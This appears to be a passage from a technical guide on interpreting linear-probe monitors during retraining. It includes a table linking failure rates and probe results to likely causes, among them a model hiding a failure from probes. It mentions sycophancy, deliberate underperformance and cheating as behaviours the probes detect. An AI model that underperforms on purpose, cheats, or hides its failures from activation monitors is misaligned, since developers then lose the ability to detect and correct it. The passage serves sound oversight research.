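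A high AUC may mean only that the probe recognises telltale words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that, in tests on sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance, removing textual evidence of the behaviour lowered AUC by 8 to 38 points. One way to check for this is to compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. If the classifier does as well, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model still represents the failure internally.

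### Interpreting the results

The failure rate and the probes together point to different next steps.

| Failure rate | Original and held-out probes | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Still work | Works | The repair worked and nothing suggests hiding |
| Falls | Weaken | Works | The activations or the remaining failures have changed |
| Stays high | Still work | Works | Removing these examples was not enough to fix the failure |
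| Stays high | Weaken | Works | The old probes no longer track the failure |
| Stays high | Weaken | Does not work | The model may be hiding the failure, or the new probe had poor data |

Weaker probes can still cause harm when the failure rate is falling. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on examples of the cheating itself from three earlier runs. It suppressed cheating in new runs too, but the activations in those runs drifted by −0.32, more than with the less specific probe. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

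If probes weaken just as much in the control model, which was trained after random deletion, ordinary training is the likely cause, and the developer can recalibrate or replace them. If they weaken only after the probe is used to select data, and this happens in several training runs, the selection is probably the cause. The developer should then return to the checkpoint and data from before that round and choose examples in another way, since filtering again with a refreshed probe would add to the selection pressure.

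The last row of the table needs the most care because a new probe can also fail if it had too few examples, read the wrong layer or the feature is no longer linear. Before concluding that retraining has hidden the failure from probes, a developer should try several layers, a nonlinear probe and more examples. If none of these works and the failure continues, probes can no longer show whether further filtering helps, and the developer has to rely on behavioural tests.
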